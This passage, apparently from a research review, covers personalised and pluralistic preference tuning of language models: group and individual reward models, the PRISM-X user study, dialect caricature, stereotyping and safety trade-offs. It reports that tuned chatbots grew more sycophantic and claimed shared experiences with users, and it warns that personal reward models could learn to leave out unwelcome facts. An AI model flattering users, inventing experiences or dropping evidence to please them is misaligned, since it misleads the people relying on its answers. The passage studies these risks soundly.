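Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) found in *Aligned but Flattened* that supervised fine-tuning can have this effect without any preference tuning. They trained six models on survey answers from 14 countries and had them answer as particular people, such as a female teacher in China. After training, the models matched the real respondents better, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But the average difference between simulated people from different countries fell from at least 17.5 points to below 11 for every model. The average difference between real respondents from different countries was 37.9 points.

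The same behaviour can explain both changes. If someone's age, sex and education barely predict how often they attend religious services, the most common answer is the best single guess. A score that counts matches rewards a model for making that guess every time. A model that learned "what Nigerians find persuasive" from similar data might write in the most popular style for every Nigerian.

### Separate scores for groups and individuals

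Developers can model raters' preferences separately within one reward model instead of training a model for each country. The score r(x, y, u) then depends on the user or group u as well as the prompt x and the answer y.

In the earlier example of pooling, 70% of raters usually preferred the factory summary and 30% usually preferred the resident's account, but the summary got the higher score for everyone. If each group had its own score, a chat model that starts out equally likely to write either text would, at b = 1, write the summary for 90% of requests from the larger group and 20% from the smaller one. At b = 0.1, it would write the summary for over 99.9% of the larger group's requests and under 0.1% of the smaller group's. Separate scores stop the majority from deciding for everyone, but with heavy optimisation each group can still end up getting almost only the style it usually prefers.

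Without information about who is asking, a chat model needs one policy for everyone. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) trains a reward model for each group, then trains the chat model to raise whichever group's score is lowest. In a test where one group supplied twice as much data as the other, this raised the smaller group's win rate from 48.9% under a single reward model to 55.6%, and the larger group's from 55.6% to 57.8%.

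To apply this method to the factory question, a developer must decide how to compare the groups' scores. The ratings don't settle this, because Bradley-Terry scores measure only the differences between answers and so can't show which group is worse off. If the developer sets each group's average score for the two texts to zero, the method's best policy is to write each text half the time, so everyone would get the style they usually reject in half of their answers. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) adds that the method works less well for a minority group as that group's share of the data shrinks, and proposes using everyone's ratings to learn what the groups have in common.

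Reward models for individuals need data from each person. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods. The simplest trains a separate reward model for each user. Another trains a single model on everyone's choices and learns a set of numbers to represent each user's tastes. It was the most accurate of the eight, beating separate models by up to 6%, because it could learn from similar users.

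The benefit depended on how much people disagreed. When five real people rated summaries of Reddit posts, each agreed with the majority 81 to 87% of the time, and most methods performed about equally well. One synthetic dataset had eight users, one of whom agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. For that user, the pooled reward model failed, a separate model worked, and the shared approach only partly worked.

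For new users, a method designed to learn from a few examples used only 30 to 300 comparisons to come close to the accuracy of separate models trained on about 100,000. Even 30 comparisons is a lot to ask of someone with a question about a factory.

The simulated users in P-SOUPS, another dataset in the study, had opposing preferences about expertise, level of detail and style. Personalisation helped more there than on the other datasets, so reward models can learn opposing stylistic tastes when the data contain them. But the dataset's designers built in these disagreements, so it can't show how common they are among real people.

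### Personal tuning tested on returning participants

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation on the people whose ratings had trained the models. About two years after the original PRISM study, 530 participants from 52 countries returned to talk with four chatbots side by side, without knowing which was which.

One chatbot was an unmodified Llama 3.1. Another was trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings. A third was trained on the same ratings but added ten learned tokens representing the individual participant. The fourth had no extra training but had a written description of the participant in its prompt.

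| Chatbot | Favourite after one answer | Rating compared with unmodified (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| Description in prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from tuning on a varied group of people, and adapting to the individual added only about 1.5 points. Kirk and colleagues suggest that many preferences are shared, and that participants may have raised the same subjects as before, which would let the pooled model adapt to them through their questions. Each extra 100 characters also multiplied the odds of being the favourite by 1.57. The personalised model kept a significant advantage after adjusting for length, but the pooled model lost more of its lead.

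The style results only partly support the idea that preference tuning favours institutional prose. GPT-5.4 scored the answers on several traits from 1 to 10. The tuned chatbots were 0.11 points less opinionated than the other two, which fits PRISM raters' taste for neutrality. But they were also 0.50 points more sycophantic and scored 0.63 points higher for "relationship-seeking", which includes acting as a social peer and claiming shared experiences. Both tuned chatbots started from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so that stage can't explain the change. Ratings from a varied group of people made this model friendlier as well as slightly more neutral. If a model tries to be friendly by claiming to know what living near a factory is like, it is giving false testimony.

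Researchers often test personalisation on simulated users, so the team repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, the simulations reproduced the chatbots' overall ranking but matched a participant's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This rose to 40% when GPT-4o judged the participant's own conversations instead. Participants' ratings and rankings agreed with each other on a favourite 69% of the time.

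Simulated users also wrote in polished, wordy prose, while real people were informal and often terse. On a 10-point scale of naturalness, real people averaged 7.3 and simulated users 2.3. A developer who tested several styles of argument on simulated users would be testing them on an audience that writes mostly in one style.

### Adapting the methods to form of argument

None of these experiments offered a real choice between summary, testimony, advocacy and argument from precedent. PRISM-X and P-SOUPS come closest because they include tone or style. CARE tests cultural knowledge, norms and opinions, and PLURAL tests values.

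CARE's method would be the easiest to adapt. Native speakers could write the same facts in several forms in their own language, and other native speakers could rate them. Its results suggest that a modest number of ratings could make a difference if the model can already write in those forms. PLURAL's method would be harder because the language model that generates the data would have to use a respondent's nationality and values to predict which arguments persuade them. This could produce the stereotypes that the survey was supposed to prevent.

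### Caricature and guesses about the user

Models sometimes overdo a style when asked to use it. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, 2026), the linguist Maria Kuteeva describes asking ChatGPT-4 to rewrite one of her abstracts in Nigerian English. The result drew heavily on Nigerian Pidgin, with phrases such as "these big-big AI language tools", and Kuteeva judged that it would no longer count as academic writing. The model had changed the register as well as the dialect, although Nigerian scholars also write formal English.

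Christian Mair reports similar results for Jamaican English, where the model produced a lot of Jamaican Creole. When he asked for British English, it couldn't keep to British spelling for more than a few paragraphs. These are individual linguists' experiences with a few prompts, so they can't show how often the problem occurs, but they fit Fleisig and colleagues' finding that native speakers rated GPT-4's imitations of their varieties as more stereotyping than GPT-3.5's.

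Wu and Bodhwani offer a way to detect such exaggeration, which is to compare both the default and the steered output with what people actually write:

improvement = distance(default, people) − distance(steered, people)

Suppose 30% of the sentences in real campaigners' letters contain a demand, compared with 5% in a model's default letters. If asking for a campaigner's letter raises the model's figure to 70%, the gap between its letters and real ones grows from 25 percentage points to 40. The improvement is −15 points, even though the request clearly changed the model's writing.

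On the same task, one method can exaggerate the differences between countries while another flattens them. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) compares methods of simulating survey respondents. In 33 of 36 combinations of country and model, one method placed the simulated respondents further from the average of all countries than the country's real respondents were. Another placed them too close, also in 33 of 36. Correcting one error could therefore introduce the other.

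The danger grows when a system guesses who the user is. Someone who writes "kindly do the needful" may well be Indian, but the phrase doesn't show whether they want an answer built on proverbs, statistics or family stories. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a model that defaults to the average values of a user's country risks stereotyping that user. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions that different groups answer similarly, because a model that gives different answers for those groups is relying on a stereotype.

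Models can be adapted to users' stated preferences instead of guesses about them. PRISM-X participants gave an average acceptability rating of 74 out of 100 to personalisation based on preferences they had actively expressed, and 53 to methods that inferred preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history. Stated preferences can also last, since 92% of participants shown the description of an ideal model they had written two years earlier agreed that it still reflected what they wanted. A user could write "tell me what residents say, in their own words". For editing, instructions to preserve the writer's voice already partly serve this purpose.

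### Effects on safety and accuracy

Personalisation can damage a reward model's other abilities. Dong and colleagues took a reward model trained for safety and reasoning and continued training it on individual users' choices. Its performance on safety and reasoning tests fell by as much as 20% when it was trained on the two synthetic datasets, but hardly changed when it was trained on the Reddit summaries, where raters mostly agreed. The losses came from fitting reward models to narrow sets of preferences, so they don't show that a wider range of styles is unsafe in itself.

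Keeping disagreement in the data can make a model safer. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, then trained seven models on the ratings. Using every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's verdict. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well, even though it too reduces them to a single score. Much of the benefit may therefore come from recording how toxic people thought an answer was, rather than from keeping the minority's views separate.

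Other conflicts come from the preferences themselves. If a survey respondent thought bribery was justifiable, PLURAL's data include arguments for bribery. Models trained on these data improved little on gender equality, possibly because matching some countries' views would have contradicted their safety training. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, accepts that personalisation can create filter bubbles and make manipulation easier, and proposes allowing personalisation only within safety limits that apply to everyone. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) similarly suggests combining personal reward models with a shared safety model, because a reward model that learns only from one person's past choices may exaggerate them.

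A safety filter wouldn't protect accuracy in the factory case. If the resident dislikes hearing that Sunday traffic is also lighter, a personal reward model could learn to reward leaving that out, and nothing in the answer would look unsafe. Developers could reduce this risk by letting users choose an answer's form but not its evidence. Neither CARE's nor PLURAL's training reduced performance on general tests of ability, which is fairly reassuring about accuracy, but those tests don't measure whether a model that tells the resident's story still mentions the traffic.
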